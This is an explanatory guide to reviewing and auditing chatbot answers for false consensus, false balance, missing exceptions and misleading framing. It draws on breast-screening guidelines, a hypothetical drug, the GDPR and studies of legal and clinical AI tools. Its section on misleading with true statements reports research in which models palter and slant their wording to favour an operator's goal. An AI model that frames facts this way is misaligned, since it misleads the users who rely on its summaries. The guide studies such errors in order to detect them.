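| American College of Physicians | 50, or earlier after discussion | Every 2 years | 13 to 18 |
| U.S. Preventive Services Task Force | 40 | Every 2 years | 18 |
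| American Cancer Society | 45, or 40 by choice | Yearly to 54, then every 1 or 2 years | 20 to 35 |
| American College of Radiology | 40 | Yearly | 35 |

Suppose a chatbot finds the Task Force's statement and answers, "Experts recommend a mammogram every two years from age 40." The Task Force does recommend this, but no other body in the table recommends that schedule for all women. The radiologists recommend about twice as many mammograms, and a woman in England who waited for her invitation would start screening at least ten years later. Replacing "experts" with "the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force" makes the sentence true.

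Narrowing the question works better than making the claim vaguer. All five bodies recommend or offer regular mammograms to women of 60, so an answer can report agreement about that age. A vaguer claim, such as "Experts recommend regular mammograms from your forties", still conflicts with the NHS schedule and turns the physicians' discussion into a recommendation.

The count also depends on which bodies someone includes. Four of these five are American, so "three of five bodies start by 45" is little evidence of what bodies in the rest of the world recommend. The bodies also have slightly different roles. The NHS decides whom to invite across a whole population, so not inviting women at 45 doesn't mean it advises every woman of that age against a mammogram.

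#### When a source claims the agreement

The radiologists' statement contains its own claims of consensus. According to the American College of Radiology, most experts do not support later or less frequent screening, and the physicians' advice conflicts with that of nearly every other national society. Two of the five societies it names as examples also issued the statement. Their members read mammograms for a living, which gives them relevant expertise and a stake in the outcome.

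The statement adds that the Task Force and the American Cancer Society "agree" that yearly screening from 40 saves the most lives. That claim is only about lives saved. A recommendation also has to consider harms such as false alarms, so the Task Force recommends screening every other year, and the Cancer Society leaves the years from 40 to 44 to the woman's choice. An answer that shortened the claim to "the Task Force and the American Cancer Society agree on yearly screening from 40" would misstate both bodies' recommendations.

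A reviewer who finds "most experts" in a source should look for a count that supports it. If there is none, the accurate wording attributes the claim to the source, as in "the American College of Radiology says that most experts…".

#### Agreement needs a date

Expert bodies also change their positions, sometimes in opposite directions. In 2015, the American Cancer Society raised its starting age for yearly screening from 40 to 45, as Scientific American's *American Cancer Society Eases Mammogram Recommendations* reported. The Task Force was then recommending 50 for most women. It now recommends 40, which is earlier than the Society's starting age. An answer based on a 2015 article could report both bodies' positions from that time accurately and still be wrong about the Task Force's current one.

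### Why models overstate agreement

The amount of text expressing an opinion is different from the share of experts who hold it. Models tend to favour frequent wording, so Wachter and colleagues expect them to favour common beliefs and schools of thought too, and to make public knowledge more uniform.

Suppose 60% of the text on a question favours one treatment and 40% favours another. A model that always chose the more common continuation would recommend the first treatment every time, so a 60–40 split would look like unanimity.

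The same mechanism can make a minority opinion look general if its supporters write more than everyone else. Let *p* be the share of experts who hold the opinion, and *r* the amount each of them writes compared with each of the others:

share of the text = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + 1 − *p*)

If 10% of experts hold an opinion and each writes nine times as much as each of the other experts, they produce half the text. If each writes 30 times as much, they produce 77% of it. Copying can also make an opinion look more common than it is, because a hundred websites reprinting one press release adds text without adding experts.

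This argument is simplified and is based on how models work, not on measurement. Developers select the models' training data, and Wachter and colleagues accept that further training on authoritative sources can bring answers closer to the evidence.

#### Generalising from a few search results

Chatbots that search the web can also overstate agreement if they find sources from only one side. If experts split 70 to 30 and a chatbot finds three sources at random, the chance that all three agree is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. With ten sources, the chance is about 3%.

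Search results aren't random, though, which can make the problem worse. A search for "drug X recommended first treatment" is more likely to bring up the panel that recommends it than the two that don't. Several results may also repeat one press release. The chatbots that Liu and colleagues tested found only part of the relevant research, even when users asked for individual studies.

Sources can also misstate an organization's position. PhillyVoice's *New AI tool that predicts 5-year breast cancer risk* (2026) reports that the American Cancer Society recommends starting yearly mammograms at 40. On its own page, the society lists them as optional until 45. A chatbot that found the article and the radiologists' statement would have two sources that appear to agree on yearly screening from 40, though the article misreports the society's position.

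A reviewer can counter this by searching for disagreement. For drug X, that means searching for "high blood pressure guidelines first treatment" without the drug's name, then opening the guidelines of at least one other body and, if possible, another country. The user can also ask the chatbot which official bodies have a position, what each recommends and when each published it, so that the answer is less likely to refer only to "experts".

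### How often answers give only one side

*DeepTRACE* measured one-sidedness in nine public AI systems in August 2025, using 168 debate questions based on topics from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against. Many of the questions lean towards one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model divided each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against.

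The researchers also had a model rate the confidence of each answer from 1 to 5. They called an answer overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5. In a sample of 100 answers, the model's confidence ratings correlated fairly well with human ones (0.72, where 1 is perfect).

| System | Average number of sources | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
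| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Answers with more sources weren't reliably more balanced. YouChat listed more than seven times as many sources as Perplexity but was one-sided equally often. Cautiously worded answers could also be one-sided. Copilot's answers were the most one-sided, yet none of them scored as overconfident. A reviewer therefore can't treat "may" and "some evidence suggests" as signs that an answer has covered the disagreement.

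Some of the one-sidedness came from how the questions were framed. The researchers describe GPT-5's deep research mode giving one-sided answers to both versions of the same debate question, each time agreeing with the user's framing. A neutral question might have produced a more balanced answer.

The measure is also crude. An answer that correctly rejected a baseless claim without offering anything in its favour would count as one-sided, while one with twenty statements for a claim and one against would count as balanced. The percentages therefore don't give a rate of false consensus, because calculating that would also require knowing what the experts think.

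#### Answers to conflicting sources

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, identified the kind of disagreement among the sources before judging the answer. They collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators with training in linguistics classified the results for each question and resolved their differences, and a third reviewed their decisions. The categories also work well for breast screening, as the examples in this table show.

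| Relation between the sources | Example from breast screening | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two reports of the NHS starting age | Answer plainly |
| Complementary | Yearly scans from about 30 for women at high risk, and from 45 for women at average risk | Explain which advice applies to whom |
| Outdated | The Task Force's old starting age of 50 and its current 40 | Use the current one |
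| Misinformation | The news report that turns an option at 40 into a recommendation | Go by the reliable source |
| Conflicting opinions | The physicians' advice and the radiologists' | Report both sides neutrally |

Only the last row shows a disagreement between experts. An answer that presented the society's advice for women at high risk as conflicting with its advice for other women would describe a dispute that doesn't exist.

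The researchers gave several models the search results and asked for an answer with references. A judging model then decided whether each answer treated the disagreement as it should, and it matched human judgement in 89 of 100 test cases. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, which did best with an ordinary prompt:

| Relation between the sources | Ordinary prompt | Model first names the relation | Model told the right relation |
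|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model handled conflicting opinions properly in just over a third of cases. Cattan and colleagues examined 40 failures from all categories and found that answers to disputed questions either gave only one opinion or gave several but strongly favoured one.

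Yet across the whole test, the search results supported an average of 96.2% of the factual sentences in the same model's answers. An answer could hide a dispute even when its sources supported almost every sentence, so checking claims one at a time against their references will miss many cases of false consensus.

The model's score on conflicting opinions doubled when it first had to name the kind of disagreement. Telling it the right kind helped more, so a user who knows that a topic is disputed should say so in the prompt. Both studies tested systems from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

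### The opposite error

*False balance* means giving two positions equal treatment when the evidence or the experts strongly favour one. An answer that gave one paragraph to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and another to people who deny it would mislead readers even if both paragraphs were accurate.

The model scored 78.4% where sources didn't conflict. Cattan and colleagues found that the failed answers often included needless doubt or listed several possible answers, which is a mild form of this error. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model presented 258 and "over 260" as figures from different sources, though the first was just older. A better answer gave the latest figure, 279 as of March 2024, and described the others as out of date.

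Reducing false consensus can increase false balance. When the model named the kind of disagreement first, its score rose by 37.1 points on disputed questions and fell by 3.7 points where there was no conflict. The test contained 115 disputed questions and 161 without conflict, a mixture that the researchers warn isn't typical of real searches. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 questions are disputed and the rest have no conflict:

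- disputed questions answered better: 0.371 × 50 ≈ 19
- undisputed questions answered worse: 0.037 × 950 ≈ 35

On these figures, the extra step would do more harm than good if fewer than about 9% of questions were disputed. The drop of 3.7 points is only about six answers and could be due to chance. Hiding a medical dispute may also be worse than adding an unnecessary "some sources differ". But an instruction to "always present both sides" is a poor default.

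### A live dispute or a few dissenters

To decide how much space a dissenting opinion deserves, a reviewer can start by comparing the conclusions of official bodies that have examined the evidence. If they differ, as they do on the starting age for screening, the question is still disputed. If bodies in several countries agree and the objections come from a few individuals, the question is probably settled.

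Specialists' replies to new evidence are another good sign of whether they agree. Physician's Weekly's *UK Age Trial* describes a trial that randomly assigned women aged 39 to 41 to yearly mammograms until 48 or to no screening until about 50. Women in the first group were 25% less likely to die of breast cancer in the first ten years, with no further reduction after that. Stephen Duffy and his colleagues, who ran the trial, concluded that lowering the starting age from 50 to 40 could reduce deaths. Anthony Miller, who led a large Canadian screening trial, thought the UK trial was well conducted but replied that it couldn't resolve the debate because it had no group of women who were never offered screening.

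It also helps to ask what the experts disagree about. Here they disagree partly about facts, such as how often screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The American College of Radiology puts this *overdiagnosis* at 10% or less, while Miller's team estimated 22% of the invasive cancers that mammography detected in their trial. The experts also disagree about how to weigh benefits against harms, so two panels could agree on every number and still choose different starting ages. Imaging Technology News (2015) reports that the American Cancer Society's panel accepted that screening helps women in their early forties, but found their risk lower and the harms somewhat greater than for older women.

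None of these signs is decisive, because official bodies can be slow to change and a correct new idea usually starts with a few people. The number of pages supporting each side is no guide at all, for the same reason that it misleads a model.

The same person can also be part of a live dispute on one question and a dissenter on another. Miller's doubts about starting at 40 have company, since the NHS and the American College of Physicians don't recommend routine screening at that age either. But his team also concluded that yearly mammograms at 40 to 59 don't reduce deaths beyond physical examination or usual care, as long as good drug treatment is widely available. All five bodies recommend or offer screening to women in their late fifties. If a woman of 58 asks whether to have a mammogram, an answer that gave both positions equal space would be false balance, and one that claimed all researchers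 agree would be false consensus. A proportionate answer could read:

> The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, the NHS and three other bodies recommend or offer regular mammograms at your age, but they differ on how often. A large Canadian trial found that yearly mammograms did not reduce deaths from breast cancer, and its lead researcher disputes the benefit.

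## Finding missing exceptions and missing context

The last sentence of the constructed answer, "Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take it", is false. But an answer can mislead just as badly when all its sentences are true, as in this version:

> A trial published in 2021 found that drug X lowered blood pressure in adults aged 65 to 80 with mild high blood pressure. One of three guideline panels recommends it as the first treatment.

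Every claim here matches the record, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would find nothing to correct. A 70-year-old with kidney disease could still conclude that X is suitable for them, although the label warns against giving it to such patients. Nothing in the answer points to the missing warning, so the reviewer has to read the source first and then check what the answer leaves out.

### Reading the source for conditions

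1. Read the source before rereading the answer, and mark every word that limits a statement, such as "unless", "except", "only" and "excluded". Mark every threshold too, such as an age, a dose, a date or a sum of money.
2. Look for each marked condition in the answer. It survives if a reader could learn it from the answer, whatever the wording.
3. For each missing condition, ask whether a reader who knew about it would do something different.

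The table applies these steps to the record on drug X and the original constructed answer.

| Marked words in the record | In the answer? | Would a reader act differently? |
|---|---|---|
| "warns against giving them X" | No | Yes, people with kidney disease would avoid X |
| "excluded people with kidney disease" | No | Yes, they would know that the trial didn't test X on people like them |
| "aged 65 to 80" | Only the lower limit | Perhaps, if they are over 80 |
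| "mild" | No | Yes, if their high blood pressure is severe |
| "4 mmHg … more on X than on placebo" | No | Yes, if they need a larger fall |
| "12 weeks" | No | Perhaps, if they expect to take X for years |
| "two hospitals" | No | Rarely |

The two entries about kidney disease are different facts. The trial excluded these patients, so it provides no evidence on whether X is safe for them. The label's warning is advice not to give them the drug. If an answer mentioned only the exclusion, readers could conclude that X was merely untested in these patients.

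Adding the missing exception to the original sentence doesn't fully repair it. "Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure can take it, except people with kidney disease" suggests that kidney disease is the only reason not to take X. The record doesn't support that, and the label may contain other warnings. It is safer to drop the general permission:

> The drug's label warns against giving X to people with kidney disease, and the trial did not include them. The label may list other warnings worth checking.

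"Drug X lowers blood pressure" also omits the effect size, which could lead a patient to expect that X alone will get them to their target. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 152 mmHg and their doctor wants it below 140. If X lowers it by the trial's average of 4 mmHg, it will still be 148.

### Consent under the GDPR

A rule can also lose its alternatives. Wachter and colleagues note a case in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, listed explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Consent is a lawful basis, but Article 6(1) of the regulation requires only that "at least one" of six grounds applies:

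- the person has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps they have requested before entering one;
- it is necessary to meet a legal obligation;
- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, such as their life;
- it is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority;
- it is necessary for someone's legitimate interests, except where the person's own interests or rights override them.

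A reviewer looking for limiting words in the article would mark "only if", "at least one", "necessary" and "except where". The phrase "at least one" alone shows that the chatbot's claim is wrong.

The word "explicit" is also wrong. Article 6(1) refers simply to consent. Explicit consent appears in Article 9, which covers sensitive data such as health records, and even there it is only one of several conditions that can make processing lawful.

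The mistake could affect what an employer does. Suppose the law requires a company to report its employees' pay to the tax authority. If the company believed the chatbot, it would ask the employees to consent. That would offer them a choice they didn't have, because the company would have to report their pay even if they refused or later withdrew their consent.

"Consent is not required" would also be wrong, because consent is required when no other lawful basis applies. An accurate correction is "Processing personal data requires a lawful basis, and consent is one of the six in Article 6(1)."

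### Exceptions in another document

Marking the conditions in a source helps find a missing condition only if the source states it. The text of a statute doesn't show whether a court later struck it down, and the text of a judgment doesn't show whether a higher court later overruled it.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found several errors of this kind in AI tools for legal research. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, all of which search legal databases before answering. They had registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't choose them to make the tools look good or bad.

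The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was *misgrounded*, meaning it cited a source that didn't support its claim. More than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI were hallucinated, and one in three from Westlaw. A fourth reviewer labelled 48 of the answers without seeing the earlier labels, and the two sets of labels matched 85.4% of the time.

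LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The claim was defensible only in that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that makes unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real and discusses the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case. Someone who relied on the answer would think the law was still in force.

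A real citation can also pass the usual legal check and still support a rule that is no longer law. Lawyers use databases that flag overruled cases. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI when courts apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which carried a positive symbol because no court had overturned it. But the test came from an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The reviewer therefore has to find the case that established the rule and check whether it still stands.

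Sentences without citations need extra attention. The researchers repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any that the database has flagged. If so, the claims that most need checking lose their citations. In one answer, the tool stated a general rule correctly, then added an exception from a case that the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on that point. An answer can therefore mislead by including an outdated exception as well as by omitting a valid one.

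The hallucination rates cover false and misgrounded statements, not omissions. The researchers labelled an answer correct if it contained accurate information, even if it didn't fully address the question, so some of the answers they counted as correct may lack an exception. The tests date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards, so the figures don't describe current products.

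### Omissions in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write medical notes from transcripts of 25 consultations with family doctors. They used 18 set-ups for each transcript, which gave 450 notes. Two clinicians compared every sentence of each note with the transcript to find unsupported content. They also compared every sentence of the transcript with the note to find clinically relevant information that was missing. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

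They called an error *major* if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment unless someone corrected it.

| | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The percentages in the second row have different denominators, so the counts are easier to compare. Asgari and colleagues are right that a single hallucination is more likely than a single omission to cause harm, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 3.4 times as many major errors. A reviewer who checked only what the notes contained could have found at most 84 of the 370 major errors, or 23%.

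These totals depend heavily on a few bad set-ups. Two of the 18 produced 108 of the 286 major omissions. In one of the two, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. This set-up produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 for a similar set-up without the extraction step.

More specific instructions reduced major omissions. One revised prompt told the model to preserve quantities, include important negative findings such as the absence of a fever, and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. In another series of revisions, they fell from 61 to none. The researchers changed several parts of the prompts at once, were working on their own product, and reused the same 25 consultations, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

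Their prompts also told the model to write "not mentioned" or "unknown" where the transcript lacked a detail. A user can similarly ask the chatbot to list who should not take drug X and whom the trial excluded, and to write "not stated" if its sources don't cover this. The reader can then see that information is missing, which is safer than not knowing.

People also leave things out of notes. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. GPT-4's notes averaged a similar 3.8 omissions, though the two studies may have counted omissions differently.

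#### Other medical measurements

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* also reports more omissions than hallucinations, in a test of treatment recommendations for stroke. A model working alone had an average omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6%. With several AI agents working together, the rates were 24.5% and 20.6%. These rates are much higher than those for clinical notes, but the tasks and counting methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

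Many omissions do little harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Both models invented some information and left out some that was clinically relevant, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

Few researchers have measured harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risks to patients. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, have since developed a framework for analysing these risks. It is based on FMECA, an engineering method that typically ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they happen and how hard they are to detect. Difficulty of detection is important for omissions because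 a missing warning can be a severe failure that is almost impossible to notice.

### Small words that change a rule

Sometimes a model includes a condition in its answer but misreads the word that expresses it. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions about Scrum, a set of rules for organising software teams. With its best prompt, each model scored above the pass mark of 85%, at 92.4%, 97.5% and 90.7% respectively.

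Some of the remaining errors depended on a single word. One true-or-false question was "The Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal". The Product Backlog is the team's list of work, and under Scrum's official guide it must have a Product Goal. "Might" makes this requirement sound optional, so the statement is false according to the answer key. All three models marked it true with every type of prompt.

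The models also agreed that the Product Owner is "the main person responsible for engaging the stakeholders". Many companies work this way, but the guide gives the responsibility to the whole team. Telling them to base their answers on the guide didn't help.

Another question was about when a team should refine the items on its list. The models accepted the answer "During the Sprint, if they have not been refined in the previous Sprints". Teams do refine items during a Sprint, which is a short, fixed period of work, but the "if" condition isn't in the guide.

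These examples show that models can agree on how to read a rule and still be wrong. But the researchers selected the examples from the models' mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how often small words cause errors. Certification questions also use tricky wording on purpose, and some of the answer keys are debatable. In one case, the key was based on a general rule about where to record improvements, while the models used a more specific passage that lets the team record some of them elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the question was ambiguous.

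A reviewer can test a limiting word by replacing it with a stronger or weaker one. If "must" in the source has become "might" in the answer, or "a person responsible" has become "the main person responsible", the rule has changed even though the important nouns are the same.

### True information about a different case

A chatbot may also find a true statement but apply it outside its scope, for example to the wrong date. California's minimum wage was $10 an hour on 1 January 2016, but that doesn't answer a question about 1 January 2015, when it was $9.

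In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this kind of mismatch misleads models. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and paired each with three short passages. One gave the right answer. Another was true but pointed to a wrong answer because it concerned a different time, place or person. The third falsely applied that same wrong answer to the case in the question.

Six open models answered the questions with and without the passages. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly without any passage, so the passages caused the errors.

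| Passage given to the model | Chose the wrong answer it pointed to |
|---|---|
| True, about a different case | 29.3% |
| False, about the right case | 75.4% |
| True, about a different case, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, about the right case, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

One of the models, OLMo-2-13B, fell for the true but irrelevant passage 72.8% of the time. The average for the other five was 20.6%.

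Each passage stated its scope, but when asked directly whether the passage applied to the question, the models recognised that it didn't in only 62.4% of cases. Even when a model recognised this, it chose the wrong answer in the main test 20.3% of the time.

Telling the models to use only applicable information reduced errors from 29.3% to 15.1%, but mostly because they declined to answer far more often. The share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Supplying the correct passage worked much better. A user who wants to know whether someone with kidney disease can take a drug should give the chatbot the drug's label, instead of only telling it to be careful with the trial.

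The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models may do better. But each passage was a single sentence with a clear scope, and Wang and colleagues expect mismatches to be harder to detect in long documents.

A reviewer should write down the scope of the question before opening the source. For drug X, that might be "an 83-year-old woman with severe high blood pressure and healthy kidneys". The trial's patients don't match her in age or severity, so an accurate summary of the trial can't answer her question by itself.

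### Misleading with true statements

This sentence about drug X is an example of paltering, or misleading with true statements:

> No patient with kidney disease came to harm in the trial.

The claim that the trial of X found no harm to patients with kidney disease is true, because the trial included no such patients, but it sounds like evidence that X is safe for them. A reviewer who searched the article for such harm would find none and might mark the claim as supported.

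When people palter, they usually do it deliberately. A reviewer doesn't need to decide whether a model has intentions, because the answer needs the same correction either way. Liang and colleagues found in *Machine Bullshit* that training on human feedback can make models palter more.

Instructions can also bias an answer. A company that runs a chatbot may tell it to increase sales or enrolment, and users normally can't see these instructions. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether a goal like this changes how models present a fixed set of facts. It used 160 scenarios about decisions in areas such as finance, healthcare and law, each with three facts for a choice and three against it. Twelve models, or versions of models, summarised the facts once with neutral instructions and once with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in a health plan. None of the goals asked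 for deception.

The models rarely left facts out. Even when given a goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. The researchers describe the effect on selection as small, but the share of summaries missing at least one fact rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The models had only six short facts to summarise, so there was little need to cut any. The effect of a goal on selection might be larger with a long source, which gives a model more to leave out.

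Order and wording changed more. When given a goal, the models put a favourable fact before an unfavourable one about 11 percentage points more often, counting ties as half. All 12 models also described the facts in more favourable terms. In one example, a neutral summary gave a health plan's annual limit on out-of-pocket costs as $8,900, while the summary written to increase enrolment gave it as "just $8,900". The plan covered care outside its network only in listed emergencies, which the second summary described as an "emergency safety net".

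Qwen3-8B, one of the 12 models tested, judged the wording of all the summaries, and its scores matched a human check on 79 of 100 examples. The researchers also asked two people to compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. For each pair, they could pick the summary that gave a more favourable impression than the facts justified, or pick neither. They picked the summary written with a goal in 56% of their judgements on the pairs that the test scored as most distorted, and in 14% on those it scored as least distorted.

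The effect was strongest in scenarios about the media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest average distortion, but both shifted their wording.

Checking for missing facts would not catch most of this distortion. After that check, the reviewer should ask, as the researchers asked their readers, whether the whole answer gives a more favourable impression than the full record justifies. One way to find out is to rewrite the answer with the unfavourable facts first and without words such as "just" and "only". If the rewritten version would lead someone to a different decision, the order or wording of the original affects that decision.

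### Which omissions matter

One objection is that every summary leaves things out. A chatbot that repeated every condition in a drug's label would be no easier to use than the label, and readers could miss the most important warning among the others.

In the clinical notes, most shortening was harmless. On average, a consultation had 110 sentences and its note had 29, but clinicians marked only 3.8 of the 110 as omissions, and 0.6 as major. So leaving out part of the source isn't in itself an error.

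An omission is an error when the missing detail is *material*. Asgari and colleagues classify an omission as a major error if it could change the diagnosis or treatment, a standard that works well in medicine. Giannouris and colleagues use a more general test, whether a fact could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. A reviewer can name a likely reader, add the missing detail to the answer, and ask whether that reader would act differently.

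The result depends on the reader.

| Missing detail | Patient deciding whether to take X | Researcher planning another trial of X |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about kidney disease | Material | Material |
| Fall of 4 mmHg | Material | Material |
| Two hospitals | Not material | Material |
| Trial ran in 2019 | Not material | Perhaps material |

When the reviewer doesn't know who will read the answer, they should consider everyone it addresses. "Anyone over 65 with high blood pressure" includes many people with kidney disease, because the two conditions often occur together. So the missing warning affects a large part of the audience.

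Whether an answer can leave out an exception also depends on the kind of claim. "Drug X is a treatment for high blood pressure" describes the drug and doesn't need to list who should avoid it. "You can take drug X" gives permission, so any reason not to take it is material. If there are too many reasons to list, the answer should put the most serious ones first, refer to the label for the rest, and avoid giving permission.

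Leaving out an exception is sometimes right. Suppose an employee asks, "Can my employer use my bank details to pay my salary without asking for my consent?" A good answer would be:

> Yes. Your employer needs them to fulfil your employment contract, which is one of the lawful grounds for using personal data under the GDPR.

Article 6(1) also contains an exception for public authorities, which can't rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their official tasks. This exception wouldn't change the answer even if the employer were a public authority, because the answer relies on the contract, not on legitimate interests. Including the exception would only make the employee wonder whether it applied to them, though a reviewer who marked every exception in the article would find it missing. The exception would decide the answer if a city council asked whether it could rely on legitimate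 interests to process residents' data for its official tasks.

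## Counting these errors across many answers

Checking one answer shows what is wrong with it, but not how often the chatbot makes such errors. Measuring the error rate requires an *audit*, in which someone asks the chatbot many questions, checks every answer in the same way and counts the errors.

### Questions, versions and repeats

An audit's error rate applies only to questions like the ones in it. To estimate how often patients get misleading answers, an auditor should take a random sample of questions that patients have asked. Harder questions help find weaknesses but produce more errors than patients would see. Either way, the auditor should finalize the questions before seeing any answers.

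The form of the questions also affects how many errors an audit finds. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the same day's BBC news. The best systems got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but their accuracy fell 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* adds that the chatbots did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Real users ask such questions, so an audit of answers about drug X could include one, such as "Why does drug X prevent strokes?"

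Companies update their chatbots often, so the auditor should record the product, model version, settings and date. The auditor should also start a new conversation for each question. Reviewers then judge each answer by the facts as of that date.

Asking each question several times shows whether the answers are stable, but it can't replace asking a wide range of questions. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes an experiment by Mesut Cicek and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research and asked ten times whether the research supported each one. In 2025, ChatGPT was right 80% of the time, and it was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses. If each answer had independently had an 80% chance of being right, ChatGPT would have been right all ten times for only about 11% of the hypotheses (0.8^10). Most of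 the errors therefore came from hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong repeatedly.

### Claim rates and answer rates

The auditor can count wrong claims or answers that contain at least one. Suppose that 3% of claims are wrong, each answer has 20 claims, and the errors are independent:

- chance that one claim is right: 97%
- chance that all 20 are right: 0.97^20 ≈ 54%
- chance of at least one error: 100% − 54% = 46%

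The chatbot's maker could truthfully say that 97% of its claims are right, and a critic could truthfully say that almost half of its answers contain an error. The share of answers with an error also depends on how long the answers are. If 3% of claims were still wrong, 14% of five-claim answers would contain an error, compared with 78% of 50-claim answers.

Errors in references tend to cluster, and errors in other claims may too. In 100 answers with 20 claims each, a 3% error rate means 60 wrong claims. These could be spread over 60 answers or concentrated in three that are wrong throughout. The auditor should therefore count both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error, instead of calculating one from the other.

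The claim rate is better for comparing chatbots that write at different lengths, and the answer rate is better for a reader deciding whether to rely on an answer. Omissions don't belong to any claim, so the auditor has to count them by answer. The auditor also has to define "correct". In Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, for example, it meant only that the overview answered the question asked.

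### Kind and severity

As the omissions about drug X showed, similar errors can differ greatly in severity, so reviewers should label severity separately from kind. Three levels are enough for most audits:

- **Minor:** the error would not materially mislead the reader.
- **Significant:** it could materially mislead the reader.
- **Serious:** a reader who acted on it could come to harm.

*What's the harm?*, a study of fake images, audio and video by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, shows how much the two labels can differ. It examined 112 pieces of false content made or altered with AI. Of these, 94 (83.9%) gave a substantially false impression, but only 46 (41.1%) had the potential to cause specific harm. In the other cases, the content was only narrowly inaccurate, too few people believed it, or those who did had no way to act on it.

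### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers should label the answers separately before they discuss them. Some of their agreement will be due to chance, which *Cohen's kappa* corrects for:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers look for significant errors in 100 answers:

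| | B finds an error | B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A finds an error** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **A finds none** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

- observed agreement: (30 + 50) ÷ 100 = 0.80
- agreement by chance: 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.52
- kappa: (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

The correction matters most for rare errors. Suppose two reviewers each find a dropped exception in six of the 100 answers, but only two answers are flagged by both. They agree on 92 answers, the two that both flagged and the 90 that neither flagged, yet kappa is only 0.29. An audit should therefore report kappa for each kind of error.

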